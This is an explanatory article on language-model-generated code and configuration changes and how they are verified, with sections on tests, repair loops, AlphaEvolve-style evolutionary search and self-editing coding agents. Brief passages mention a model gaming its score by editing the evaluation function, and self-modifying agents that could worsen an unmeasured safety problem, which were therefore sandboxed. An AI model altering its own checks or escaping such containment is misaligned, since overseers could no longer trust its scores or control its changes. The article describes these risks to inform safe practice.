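# Code and configuration changes proposed by language models, and how they are verified

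## What does it mean for a language model to propose a change, and what has to be checked?

A language model is a program that continues text, and because source code is text, it can write code. People commonly use these models to change existing software. Someone gives the model working code and a request, and the model returns a changed version, which may or may not be an improvement. *Evolving Code with A Large Language Model* (Hemberg, Moskal and O'Reilly, 2024) lists the lack of any correctness guarantee first among the unresolved problems with these models. A person or another program therefore has to check each proposed change before it replaces the old code. The same is true of changes to configuration files, which contain the settings that control how a program behaves.

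### The loop

Most systems of this kind run the same loop, starting from a program that more or less works. A person or a script sends the model the code with an instruction, such as to fix a bug or make a function faster, and the model replies with a change. Software applies the change to a copy of the program, runs checks on the copy, and either keeps it as the new version or discards it. The next round starts from whichever version was kept. In the tutorial system of Hemberg and colleagues, a badly formatted reply counts as no change, and the search continues with the existing program.

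The change is usually shared as a diff, a record of the lines it removes and adds. Programmers usually measure a diff by the number of lines or files it touches. A patch is a diff that someone submits to be applied to a program. GNU's *Comparing and Merging Files* (2023), the manual for the standard command-line tools, compares making a diff to subtracting one file from another, and patching to adding the difference back.

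Some other terms come from automated search, where the loop may run thousands of times and nobody looks at individual proposals. In this setting, each modification is called a mutation, and the procedure that produces mutations is the mutation operator. A changed program that has not yet been accepted is a candidate. An evaluator is code that runs the candidate and returns a score or a pass/fail verdict.

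In ordinary software work, the proposer is often a coding agent, a language model that reads files, edits them and runs commands in a loop. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes such an agent searching a repository (a project's stored files and their history), editing it, running the tests and proposing a patch, all in an isolated environment where people can undo a failed change. The patch then reaches the project as a pull request, a proposed change that collaborators review before merging. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, collaborators can discuss the diff line by line while automated checks run, then merge the change once it has passed the reviews and the required checks.

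A gate is any check that a candidate change must pass before it is accepted, such as compilation or review by a colleague. The most common automatic gate is a test suite, a set of fixed inputs with expected results that software runs against the program.

### A one-character edit

Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution through Large Models*, used a tiny Python function called 4-Parity to compare ways of mutating code. The function takes four bits and returns their sum modulo two, so the result is 0 when the number of ones is even and 1 when it is odd. They damaged the function on purpose, adding up to five bugs, and the fifth bug turns the 2 into a 3. With the function condensed to three lines, that edit looks like this as a diff:

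```
--- parity.py
+++ parity.py
@@ -1,3 +1,3 @@
 def parity(b1, b2, b3, b4):
     """Return 0 for even parity, 1 for odd parity"""
-    return sum([b1, b2, b3, b4]) % 2
+    return sum([b1, b2, b3, b4]) % 3
```

GNU calls this layout the unified format. The line with the @ signs gives the position of the changed section in the old and new files. A minus sign marks a line that the patch removes, a plus sign marks a line that it adds, and a leading space marks a line that is the same in both files. This edit is usually counted as one line removed and one line added, which is close to the smallest a diff can be.

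Judging this change requires knowing that the function should return parity, which the docstring (the description in triple quotation marks) states. Trying to run the file would not show which version is correct, because Python accepts both. Without the docstring, a checker could not tell from the diff whether the edit fixes a bug or introduces one. The same edit could be a fix in a function that deals items into three groups.

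The checker also needs an input on which the versions differ, which the diff doesn't supply. Four zeros give 0 under both versions, but two ones and two zeros give 2 under the edited version instead of the correct 0. To know how much damage the edit does, the checker would also have to look at the code that calls the function, which isn't in the diff either. Code that uses the result to pick from a two-entry table might crash, while code that only checks whether the result is zero will keep running and produce wrong answers.

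4-Parity is an easier case than the second function on which Lehman and colleagues ran the same experiment. That function returns the quadratic *ax*² + *bx* + *c*, and they planted bugs by changing a plus to a minus. The docstring identifies the coefficients and the variable but not the signs, and *ax*² − *bx* + *c* is also a quadratic, so someone who read the whole function and its description still could not tell which version was the original. Lehman and colleagues acknowledge that these bugs are more ambiguous.

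### Four senses of "correct"

When people call a change correct they can mean at least four things, and the difference matters because different checks bear on each.

The weakest requirement is that the changed program runs. It must parse, compile if the language requires it, and finish without crashing. In *Enhancing Genetic Improvement Mutations Using Large Language Models*, Brownlee, Callan and colleagues (2023) counted how many edits to JCodec, a Java project, passed each check. One of their random mutation operators inserts a statement that breaks out of a loop, skips ahead in it or leaves the function. Of 860 such edits that altered the code, all parsed, 295 compiled and 166 passed every unit test (a unit test exercises one small part of a program). They gave each test ten seconds and counted a timeout as a failure, since a careless edit can easily create an endless loop.

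Passing the tests is a much stronger property, but it depends on what the tests check. *Automatically Finding Patches Using Genetic Programming* (Weimer, Nguyen and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of a short C program that computes the greatest common divisor of two numbers. When the first number is 0, the program prints the right answer and then loops forever. A test that runs it on 0 and 55, and expects it to print 55 and stop, exposes the bug. A variant that removes the algorithm, prints the second number and exits would pass this test, but on 1071 and 1029 it would print 1029 instead of the correct answer, 21. A patch that passes all available tests is called plausible, whether or not it is correct, so this variant would be a plausible patch if that were the only test available.

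A change should also break nothing else, and the gutted program fails in this third sense. Weimer and colleagues therefore require a negative test case that shows the defect and positive test cases for existing behaviour that the program must keep. One positive test is enough for the divisor program, but a large project has much more behaviour to keep, and breakages build up as one change follows another. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested coding agents on chains of twenty requests from the histories of real repositories. Agents that completed most of the requests one at a time completed only about half of the chains. The share drops below two in five if a chain counts only when the agent completed every request and broke no earlier test on the way. The paper attributes this to mistakes that the agents failed to notice and then built on, since agent code that had passed verification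 was nearly as good a base for further work as human code.

The fourth sense, which people usually care about most, is that the change does what the person who asked for it wanted. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list of integers. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one program might return 1, 2, 3, 4, keeping a single copy of each number, while another might return 1, 3, 4, dropping every number that occurs more than once. Both programs run, and each would pass tests written for that interpretation of the request. A human colleague might ask which one the user meant, but a model will often pick one without asking, and the result will look fine.

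A change can also do what the user wanted and still fail the tests. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes programming tasks whose tests had a typo in the expected output, so a solution with the right spelling would fail. This is a false rejection, in which a gate rejects a correct change. In a false acceptance, a gate lets a wrong change through.

### Before language models

The loop of proposing and checking changes is older than language models. Genetic programming keeps a population of programs, scores each one, and produces the next generation from the high scorers by random mutation and by crossover, which splices parts of two programs together. Automated program repair applied this method to existing software. The system of Weimer and colleagues deletes a statement, inserts another after it, or swaps it for a different one, taking any new code from elsewhere in the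 same program. It is more likely to edit lines that run during the failing test but not during the passing ones. It discards variants that do not compile or that fail every test, and stops at the first variant that passes them all. It repaired ten C programs, 63,000 lines in total, in under 200 seconds on average. *Genetic Improvement of Software* (Petke, Haraldsson and colleagues, 2018) surveys genetic improvement, which applies the same kind of search more broadly, for instance to make software faster as well as to fix it. In all of this work, the edits were almost random, and good changes were separated from bad ones nearly entirely by tests. Lehman and colleagues replaced the random mutation operator with a language model, which can use hints in the 4-Parity docstring that a random operator cannot. The repaired function still had to pass unit tests.

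### The verification problem

Proposals take little effort to generate. In their main experiment, Lehman and colleagues generated hundreds of thousands of working Python programs, each describing a simulated walking robot. They could check that many because a simulator could run every robot with little computation and show how it moved, which was what they wanted to know. Most software can't be checked this way because it has no such simulator.

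When a model can easily generate many proposals, the accuracy of the check that accepts or rejects them matters more. Suppose, for example, that 1% of proposals are correct, and that the check accepts every correct proposal and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 proposals, it would accept 100 correct ones and 495 wrong ones. Only about one accepted change in six would be correct, even though the check rejected 95% of the wrong ones. Generating more proposals doesn't improve that ratio, but it would improve if a larger share of the proposals were correct or if the check accepted fewer wrong ones.

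The Qwen Team, who build language models, argue that coding agents have overturned the old intuition in computing that verifying a solution is easier than finding one. They regard every verifier as a proxy for what somebody wants. They also cite Rice's theorem, by which no procedure can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. That seems to me the weaker part of their case, since it is still possible to prove properties of particular programs, and anyone can check 4-Parity on all of its inputs. The more practical obstacle is that a specification, a statement of what the program should do, is usually partial or missing.

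The instructions for a change may leave out requirements that were discussed offline or that follow from the project's conventions or its maintainers' expectations. The Qwen Team found tasks whose instructions were only a few words long or pointed to a private chat. People also often can't state everything they want until they see a result that violates it. According to *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026), developers rarely build a test suite before they prompt a model. The tests arrive with the code, so the user also has to check whether the tests capture the intent. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* adds that generated tests can share the agent's mistaken assumptions. A model that misinterpreted "remove duplicates" may well write a test that expects the wrong list.

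When the specification is partial, each check measures something narrower than correctness. Successful compilation shows little about how the code behaves. Tests cover finitely many inputs. Assertions, which are conditions that a program checks while it runs, catch an error only when some execution triggers it. Expert reviewers can apply knowledge that nobody wrote down, but there are too few of them to read everything that models produce.

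A mathematical proof covers all possible inputs, but it shows only that the program meets its specification. Lahiri describes a specification for a function that should return the elements two lists have in common. It required that every element of the result appear in both lists and that the result contain no repeats. Expert reviewers had rated this specification "strong", but an incorrect function that always returns an empty list satisfies it, and a prover could confirm that.

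## How does a language model generate candidate changes to code?

Systems that use a language model to change a program differ mostly in what text they show the model, what format they have it write the change in, and what they do when its reply fails.

### A model trained on diffs

Lehman and colleagues took the most literal approach, using a diff model as their mutation operator. Other researchers had already trained this model on changes from GitHub. Each training example contained a file, a commit message (a programmer's short description of a change) and the diff. Training penalised the model only for errors in predicting the diff, so it learned to write changes rather than memorise files. The file and the diff had to fit into the model's context, the limited amount of text it can process at once, so the model could not handle large files.

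To generate a mutation, the system gives the model a commit message describing the kind of change to make, and the model writes a matching diff. Every robot program in the main experiment has a function called `make_walker`, and Lehman and colleagues wrote three messages about it. The system used "Changed make_walker function" 40% of the time, "Changed parameters in make_walker function" 30% of the time, and "Small change to make_walker function" the other 30%. In older genetic programming, people had to write rules for which parts of a program could change and how. An English message is much easier to write, but it gives less control, since the model can still write a big change when the message describes a small one.

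The search used an existing algorithm called MAP-Elites, which sorts the robots by height, width and mass into a grid of 1,728 cells and keeps the best robot found so far in each cell. The system picks an occupied cell at random, has the model mutate the program in it, and simulates the resulting robot. The new robot is kept if its cell is empty or if it travels further than the robot already there. Each run tried 1,024,000 diffs.

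A diff can fail before any robot moves if it does not fit the file or if the changed program does not run. Lehman and colleagues trained the model further (fine-tuned it) on diffs that earlier runs had accepted, and a clearly larger share of its diffs then applied and ran. More rounds of fine-tuning seemed to add less. The special training may not have been necessary, though, since general code models with a suitable prompt outperformed the diff model on the damaged 4-Parity function. Later systems have mostly used general models.

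### From one function to a whole file

FunSearch, a system from Google DeepMind, has the model write one short function from scratch each time instead of a diff. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) applies it to the cap set problem, which asks for the largest set of points with no three on a line in an *n*-dimensional grid with three values per coordinate. A person writes most of the program as a fixed skeleton, which builds the set one point at a time, always adding the highest-priority point that doesn't form a line with two points already in the set. The model writes only the function that assigns priorities, so a poor function leads to a small set, but still a valid one.

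The prompt contains two earlier versions of the function, named `priority_v0` and `priority_v1` in order of score, and ends with the header of `priority_v2`. The natural continuation is a new function in the series. Showing two versions worked better than one, and each additional version helped less. FunSearch discards the new function if it runs out of time or memory or produces invalid output. It stores the others with their scores in several separate populations, called islands, so that one early success doesn't take over the whole search. Periodically, it empties the worse half of the islands and refills them with copies of good programs from the rest.

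Romera-Paredes and colleagues needed on the order of a million samples from the model to get their results, so they chose a fast model over a better one. In eight dimensions, the search found a cap set of 512 points, larger than any known before.

AlphaEvolve lets the model edit far more of the program than FunSearch does. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes the system as a substantial enhancement of FunSearch and compares the two roughly as follows.

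| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code under evolution | one function, up to 10–20 lines | a whole file, up to hundreds of lines |
| Language | Python | any |
| Time to evaluate a candidate | at most 20 minutes on one processor | hours, in parallel, on specialised chips |
| Samples from the model | millions | thousands |
| Content of the prompt | earlier solutions | earlier solutions, results and background material |
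| Scores to optimise | one | one or several |

Needing a thousand times fewer samples makes it practical to search on problems where each candidate takes hours to evaluate, which would be impractical if the search needed a million candidates.

### One pass through AlphaEvolve's loop

The user supplies a complete program, which may be very crude, and a function called `evaluate` that runs the program and returns one or more scores. The user also puts the comments `# EVOLVE-BLOCK-START` and `# EVOLVE-BLOCK-END` around the parts that can be edited. Code outside these markers stays fixed and connects the evolving parts to the evaluator. In one example, a file that trains an image classifier, the markers enclose the network and its training settings but not `evaluate`. If `evaluate` were inside the markers, the model could raise the score by changing how it is calculated.

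Novikov and colleagues give the loop in six lines of pseudocode, which in words are:

1. Take a parent program from the database, along with some other earlier programs as inspiration.
2. Build a prompt from them.
3. Have the model generate a diff.
4. Apply the diff to the parent, which gives a child program.
5. Run the evaluator on the child.
6. Add the child and its results to the database.

The parent can be a program other than the best one so far. AlphaEvolve's database combines islands with a scheme based on MAP-Elites to keep programs with unusual designs available even when they score lower. A search that always edited the best program would be more likely to get stuck on one design.

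The prompt for the image classifier instructs the model to act as an expert software developer. It then shows an earlier program that classified 79.6% of images correctly and the current program, which reached 86.2%, followed by the rules for writing edits and a request for a new idea. It also instructs the model to pair any edit that uses a new setting with another edit that defines it. Users can add equations or research papers, and AlphaEvolve can have a model write extra instructions, which it evolves in a separate database.

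The reply in this example starts with a short explanation and then makes two edits. One increases the number of processing blocks in the network from three to six, and the other replaces the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the network during training. AlphaEvolve applies both edits before it runs the evaluator. The score therefore measures their combined effect, and AlphaEvolve can keep a harmful edit if the other edit helps more.

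AlphaEvolve used Gemini 2.0 Flash to produce many candidates quickly and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro to produce occasional better ones. Evaluating one candidate can take around 100 hours of computing, so the system spreads the work over many machines and can drop weak candidates after an early stage that needs little computing. It can also use separate model calls to grade qualities that are hard to code in `evaluate`, such as how simple a program is.

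Small changes add up over many passes. In a search for faster ways to multiply matrices, one program went through 15 mutations, which changed its optimizer, its starting values, the error measure it minimises and the range of settings it tries. One 13-line section grew to 86 lines. This work produced a procedure that multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, compared with 49 using Strassen's 1969 algorithm.

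To find out which parts of the loop matter, Novikov and colleagues removed them one at a time. On the matrix task, results got worse when the model always started from the initial program, when the prompt lacked background on the problem, when only the small model was available, and when the model could edit only the error measure instead of the whole file. The first two removals also worsened results on a geometry problem. Each setting was averaged over three runs. This is decent evidence that the search contributes something beyond repeated sampling, but both tasks are mathematical problems whose answers are easy to score.

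### What an edit format costs

AlphaEvolve normally asks for edits as SEARCH/REPLACE blocks. In this format, a repair of the 4-Parity function from earlier would look like this:

```
<<<<<<< SEARCH
    return sum([b1, b2, b3, b4]) % 3
=======
    return sum([b1, b2, b3, b4]) % 2
>>>>>>> REPLACE
```

Software finds the block's upper text in the current program and replaces it with the lower text. Because the block has no line numbers, the model doesn't have to count lines as it would in a unified diff, but it does have to copy the old text exactly. If it drops a space, tidies up a comment, or copies a line from one of the inspiration programs instead of the parent, the upper text matches nothing and the edit can't be applied. When a reply contains several blocks, an earlier one may already have changed the text that a later one has to match. A short line such as `return None` may also occur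 in several places, in which case the software has to guess which one the model meant or reject the edit.

In a full rewrite, the model prints the whole editable section again, which avoids the matching problem. AlphaEvolve can use this method when the code is very short or when a small modification isn't enough. But for a one-line fix in a 300-line program, the model would print 300 lines instead of the five in the block above, and it could accidentally change any of the other 299 lines.

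*ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) assigns a penalty to each way a model's reply can fail, and the penalties shrink as the reply gets closer to working. A reply without any SEARCH/REPLACE block scores −0.4, and one that leaves the program unchanged scores −0.3. If the changed program gives no solution, for instance because it crashes or runs out of time, the score is −0.2. If it gives a solution that breaks the rules of the problem, the score is −0.1. Only candidates that pass all these checks receive a score from the evaluator.

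### What the open successors changed

Google did not release AlphaEvolve's code, but *OpenEvolve* (2025) announced an open-source implementation within days of the white paper. The current OpenEvolve package lets users replace some of the search rules with their own, such as those that determine which island the next mutation comes from or whether a new program may displace a stored one when their scores tie.

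Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025), in *ShinkaEvolve*, focused on reducing the number of samples. One test problem, also used for AlphaEvolve, is to fit 26 non-overlapping circles into a unit square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. With 150 samples, ShinkaEvolve improved slightly on AlphaEvolve's result, from about 2.63586 to 2.63598.

Part of the saving comes from catching bad replies before they reach the evaluator. When a patch is invalid, ShinkaEvolve sends the model an explanation of the error and requests another patch. It allows full rewrites as well as SEARCH/REPLACE blocks, and software then checks that the model hasn't changed code outside the editable region. ShinkaEvolve also compares each new program's embedding, a list of numbers that represents the code, with those of stored programs. If the similarity is above a threshold such as 0.95, another model judges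 whether the difference is meaningful.

ShinkaEvolve also chooses parents more carefully. One of its rules gives a program with score *F* and *N* existing children the weight

*w* = 1/(1 + e^(−λ(*F* − *m*))) × 1/(1 + *N*),

where *m* is the median score and λ sets how strongly the rule favours high scores. The chance of selection is proportional to *w*. A program with a median score and no children has weight 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. A program far above the median with four children has a weight of about 1 × 0.2 = 0.2, so the search is two and a half times as likely to pick the mediocre program. When ShinkaEvolve chooses which language model to ask, it favours those whose mutations have improved most on their starting points.

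SEARCH/REPLACE blocks make crossover, the merging of two programs, difficult because each block edits a single parent. A model would have to find matching parts in both programs and combine them into one coherent diff, which Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) consider highly error-prone in *CodeEvolve*. Their system instead shows the model several other programs and has it work their ideas into the parent through ordinary edits. ShinkaEvolve, by contrast, does ask a model to combine two programs. CodeEvolve also keeps the error logs of failed candidates for use in later prompts, whereas FunSearch discarded its failed candidates.

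CodeEvolve found the best solution on six of nine problems, ahead of OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, when all three systems used the same model and budget. CodeEvolve's own developers reported this comparison and attribute the results to the way its components work together, so it doesn't show that their version of crossover is better.

ThetaEvolve revives an idea from Lehman and colleagues by training the model on its own results. At each step, the model generates 16 replies for each of 32 parents, for a total of 512 candidates. ThetaEvolve then uses the candidates' scores for reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring replies more likely. To discourage the model from repeating earlier programs, it penalises any program that matches a stored one when comments are ignored. Across two small models and four problems, runs with training did better than runs without it. On circle packing,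 however, an eight-billion-parameter model beat AlphaEvolve's result even without training, so a good search loop mattered more than a very large model, at least on that problem.

All of these systems start from a working program and try to improve it. Google Cloud now sells AlphaEvolve as a service, and its *Overview of AlphaEvolve* advises against using the service to turn a description or broken code into a working program. Developers usually use a simpler loop for that.

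### Sending the errors back

In a repair loop, the model writes code, and other software compiles it or runs the tests. If something fails, the model receives the error messages and tries again. This continues until the code passes or the loop reaches a fixed number of attempts. Without that limit, the loop could run forever, because a repair can introduce a new fault and the next repair can bring back the old one. Coding agents do much the same thing when they run tests and read the output.

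Reichmann, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Three the Magic Number?*, studied how many attempts are worth making, since most developers of such tools had picked a number without testing it. They ran four existing tools and a plain chat-style loop on tasks that included writing code, writing tests and translating code between languages. Each setup used three inexpensive models in turn and allowed up to ten repairs. They recorded the share of completed tasks after the first attempt and after each repair.

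The first repair brought the largest relative improvement. The first three or four repairs accounted for most of the total gain, and improvements were close to zero soon after the fifth to seventh. Gains shrank sooner for some tools than for others. OpenCodeInterpreter, a code-writing tool, gained little after the first repair, while the plain loop was still improving at the third.

The shape of the curve depended more on the tool than on the model. On the translation task, one model completed about 30% of tasks at the first attempt and another about 85%, yet both levelled off at roughly the same point. Reichmann and colleagues also ran two versions of OpenCodeInterpreter, one that showed the model the tests from the start and one that revealed test results only after a failure. The two versions had quite different initial success rates, but the gap mostly closed after a few repairs. Repair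 loops may help largely by revealing what the tests require. If so, a pass after several rounds is weaker evidence that the code is correct than a pass at the first attempt on tests the model has never seen.

These numbers are a reasonable guide for cheap models, but stronger ones may need fewer repairs. Reichmann and colleagues didn't repeat every run, so small differences between tools could be due to chance. "Completed" means that the output passed an automatic check. The curves don't show whether a sixth repair is a better use of money than a fresh attempt.

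### Agents that edit their own code

A coding agent is a program, so it can work on its own code. It usually leaves its model unchanged and edits the code around it, such as the tools for reading and editing files or the steps the agent follows. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built to do this repeatedly. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is an improvement.

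Zhang and colleagues dropped the proof because they consider it impossible in practice. In their example, even a tool for running tests may work well in one setup and confuse the coding agent in another. Whether the tool helps depends on how a trained model reacts to it, and nobody has a specification of the model's reactions that could support a proof. The Darwin Gödel Machine therefore builds the modified agent and tests it on programming tasks.

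The system starts with one simple agent that can run commands and edit files. In each round, it picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few children. The parent examines logs of its own attempts at the benchmark and proposes a feature that might help. It is then given the proposal as a programming task and implements the feature in a copy of its own code. The new agent joins the archive if it compiles and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. On one benchmark, two of the best agent's ancestors had scored lower than their own parents.

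The main runs lasted 80 rounds. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of tasks from real Python projects, the share of solved tasks rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The system searched using only 50 Polyglot tasks. The final agent solved 38.0% of those, so part of its gain on them did not carry over to the full benchmark. A single run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

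Some of the improvements changed the edit format. The initial agent could only view and replace entire files, while its descendants learned to view selected lines and replace specific strings, much as a SEARCH/REPLACE block does. Other improvements had the agent make several attempts at a task and a model choose the best one. Most of this wasn't specific to the model used in the search. When Zhang and colleagues put Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model, into the agents, the original agent solved 19.0% of a set of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%. The agent from the SWE-bench run also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which wasn't used in that search.

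Using tests instead of proof requires assuming that an agent that gets better at benchmark tasks also gets better at modifying itself. In one of the comparisons, which supports this assumption, the original agent wrote all the modifications instead of each new agent modifying itself, and the scores improved at first but soon levelled off. However, Zhang and colleagues warn that if the benchmark leaves out something like safety, the loop could make a problem worse with each generation while the scores keep rising. They ran the agents in isolated environments with time limits, and the agents could not change the code that selects parents and maintains the archive.

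## Are a model's proposals better than random edits, and how varied are they?

Generating a random edit takes almost no time or computing power, while a language model needs both for each reply. The extra computation is worthwhile if the model's proposals succeed more often than random edits, or if they include changes that random editing would almost never reach. Variety also matters, because a hundred copies of the same good edit are no more useful than one.

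### Five bugs at once

In 2022, Lehman and colleagues compared the two kinds of mutation on the damaged 4-Parity function. Each of the first four bugs misnames one variable in the sum, so `b1` becomes `c1`, `b2` becomes `c2` and so on. The fifth changes 2 to 3, as shown earlier. They applied each mutation operator to the damaged function many separate times, and counted an attempt as a success only if it repaired every bug in one step and the result passed the unit tests.

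The language model was a diff model with 300 million parameters, which was given the commit message "Fixed bugs." The random operator edited the function as a tree, where each variable, number and operation is a node. Lehman and colleagues improved the random operator's chances by restricting it to swapping nodes, since each bug amounts to one wrong node, and by tuning its mutation rate by hand.

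Even so, its success rate fell exponentially with the number of bugs, and it never repaired all five in 100,000 attempts. The diff model did repair all five, and its success rate hardly changed with extra misnamed variables, dropping only when the fifth bug introduced a different kind of mistake.

Random search fares so badly because a random edit rarely repairs several bugs at once. Suppose, for illustration, that an edit has a 1 in 20 chance of repairing any given bug, independently of the others. It would then repair two bugs at once about once in 400 attempts, and all five about once in 3.2 million. An operator that changes more nodes per attempt will reach more of the bugs but also damage more of the correct nodes.

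A search that keeps its improvements can often avoid these odds by making a large change in several small steps. That doesn't work when the edits are coupled, so that they only help in combination. In the Python version, repairing three of the four names still leaves one undefined variable, so the function still crashes and the tests show no progress. The repair is easier for the model because the function header lists the correct names, and a model that has just written `b1` is likely to continue with `b2`.

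This experiment suits a language model unusually well because the header and docstring nearly state the answer. Lehman and colleagues acknowledge that more sophisticated random operators exist. The diff model is tiny by current standards, so its exact success rate is now only of historical interest. But coupled edits remain a problem for random search, whichever model it is compared with.

### Many passing edits, many duplicates

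In 2023, Brownlee and colleagues made a similar comparison on JCodec, a Java library for encoding and decoding video. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is now several generations old, so this study is dated too. Their software picked a block of code from one of the methods that take the most running time and had the model write five different implementations of it. The software then replaced the original block with the first implementation in the reply.

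They generated 1,000 edits with each prompt and 1,000 of each random type. Statement edits copy, delete, replace or swap existing statements, while insert edits add an early exit. In a second experiment, a local search tried about 1,000 more edits of each type and built on the ones that made JCodec faster. The last column of the table comes from that search.

| Type of edit | Altered the code | Compiled | Passed all tests | Passed, duplicates removed | Best speed-up |
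|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, statement | 967 | 227 | 91 | 80 | 508 ms |
| Random, insert | 860 | 295 | 166 | 161 | 313 ms |
| Model, medium prompt | 645 | 331 | 292 | 154 | 395 ms |
| Model, detailed prompt | 606 | 250 | 230 | 110 | 316 ms |

The medium prompt includes the names of the programming language and the project, along with formatting rules. The detailed prompt also includes an example of a useful edit. When the prompt contained only the code, none of the 1,000 replies could be parsed.

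With the medium prompt, the model produced 292 passing edits, compared with 166 for the better type of random edit. With duplicates removed, the counts were 154 for the model and 161 for the random edits. More than a third of the model's 1,000 replies left the code unchanged.

Passing the tests is also a fairly easy goal for a model asked to write another implementation of the same code, because a good answer behaves the same way and need not be faster. In the search for speed, 164 of the 520 medium-prompt edits that passed made the code faster, compared with 71 of the 105 statement edits that passed. The largest speed-up also came from a statement edit, although a single best result on one project is weak evidence.

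Brownlee, Callan and colleagues (2025) did not reproduce that last finding in *Large language model based mutations in genetic improvement*. They repeated the comparison with three models on five Java projects, and a model edit gave the best speed-up on all five. The best speed-up on JCodec was 1,595 ms, from a GPT-3.5 Turbo edit. With that model's best prompt, about 77% of its edits passed the tests, compared with 12% of statement edits. Only 7% of edits from TinyDolphin, a much smaller model, passed, so a weak enough model can do worse than random edits.

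Between 78% and 94% of statement edits were unique, compared with 3% to 79% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's edits, depending on the project and the prompt. Only edits with identical text counted as duplicates, so edits with trivial differences counted as unique. Some of the model's edits changed only comments.

The model also took longer. On Commons-Net, a networking library, trying 1,000 random statement edits took as long as trying 127 edits from GPT-3.5 Turbo. At the average pass rates, about 120 random edits and 98 model edits would pass in that time. On Karate, a project with slow tests, the run with the model took only 5% longer than the run with random edits, so the model's higher pass rate required little extra time.

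### Mutation with nothing to select for

In these experiments, the model often saw the same code again, which might explain some of the repetition. A long search keeps giving the model new starting points, which could lead to more varied programs. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, tested this by having a model mutate a program 300 times in a row. They accepted every valid mutation, even if it didn't improve the program, so any pattern in the results had to come from the model and its prompt.

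The programs control an agent that moves around a grid, and they are written in a tiny language with four actions, three directions and a few conditions and control structures. For each program, Gurkan and colleagues also recorded a skeleton, which keeps the structure and replaces the details with general labels. For example, `IF(IS_HAZARD(LEFT), TURN_RIGHT, MOVE_FORWARD)` makes the agent turn right if there is a hazard to its left and move forward otherwise. Its skeleton is `IF(PRED(DIR), ACTION, ACTION)`. A mutation that changes `TURN_RIGHT` to `TURN_LEFT` produces a new program with the same skeleton.

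ChatGPT wrote 50 versions of the instruction to mutate the program, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite applied each version to three starting programs, for a total of 150 chains. In 87% of the chains, Gemini produced fewer than 20 different skeletons in 300 steps, so over 93% of the mutations in those chains returned to a structure the chain had already visited. The median chain had about ten skeletons. One chain spent most of its steps alternating between two programs.

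For comparison, Gurkan and colleagues ran 150 chains with a traditional operator that replaces a random part of the program with a randomly generated one. Those chains averaged about 270 different programs and 143 skeletons, so the language allows a lot of variety even though it is small.

Prompt wording made a large difference. Over 30 repeated chains, "Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications" gave an average of 269 programs and 140 skeletons, about the same as random mutation. "Generate a program with a small mutation applied" gave 52 programs and 1.7 skeletons. A low count is less surprising when the prompt specifies a small change, especially since the random operator could replace most of a program in one step. But "Produce a program that has been slightly restructured" also gave only 16 skeletons, and prompts with similar meanings often gave quite different results.

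Variety also depended on the model. Among seven models, Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as six programs with one skeleton, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced up to 301 programs and 225 skeletons. Gurkan and colleagues tried two models with and without reasoning, and both produced more varied programs with it. They ran each combination of model and prompt only once, so the ranking is tentative.

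It isn't clear how far these results carry over to ordinary programming languages, which have far more possible structures and are much more common in models' training data. The study also compares only program text, and programs with the same skeleton can behave very differently. A real search rejects some candidates, which might push the model out of these loops.

### What models change during a real search

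*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from searches that do use selection. Its dataset, EvoTrace, records 121 runs of four frameworks (OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve, GEPA and EvoX). The runs cover six mathematical problems in Python and ten programming-contest problems in C++. Each run lasted 100 iterations, and together they produced 10,672 different programs.

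Pelleriti and colleagues sorted the edits into nine types, with a language model assigning the labels. About two thirds of the edits received more than one label. The most common type was tuning, which changes numbers or settings and leaves the algorithm alone. The types most likely to raise the score were less common:

| Type of edit | What it does | Odds ratio for a higher score | Number of edits |
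|---|---|---|---|
| External dependency | adds or removes a software library | 3.58 | 104 |
| Efficiency | computes the same result with less work | 1.61 | 464 |
| Architectural change | replaces a core part of the algorithm | 1.55 | 1,075 |

An odds ratio of 1.61 means that the odds of a higher score were 1.61 times as high for edits with that label as for edits without it. The figure for external dependencies is the least reliable. When one of the researchers labelled 200 edits without seeing the model's answers, the two full sets of labels matched in about three quarters of cases, but external dependency was the only type with poor agreement. A change of library also often comes with a new algorithm, as in one edit that imported two optimisation libraries and rewrote most of the program around them.

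Pelleriti and colleagues conclude that most of the effort in these searches goes to the less useful kinds of edit. That seems slightly too negative about tuning, which was 1.32 times as common among edits that set a new best score as among edits in general. On the mathematical tasks, though, ordinary tuning of the numbers in an earlier program often did as well as the rest of the search.

Searches in the dataset also restored code they had deleted. In the median run, about 30% of added lines had been deleted earlier in the same lineage. Typically, a line came back after five iterations. In one run, a mutation changed `cooling_rate = 0.99992` to `0.99988`, a later one restored the old value, and the search then deleted and restored it again.

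The main text describes the lines in the 30% figure as identical to deleted ones, but according to an appendix the figure also includes lines where only the numbers differ, as well as changes to comments or spacing. Restoring a line can also be right if deleting it was a mistake. The share rose over time in 118 of the 121 runs, but some of that rise may be automatic, because a new line becomes more likely to match a deleted one as deleted lines accumulate.

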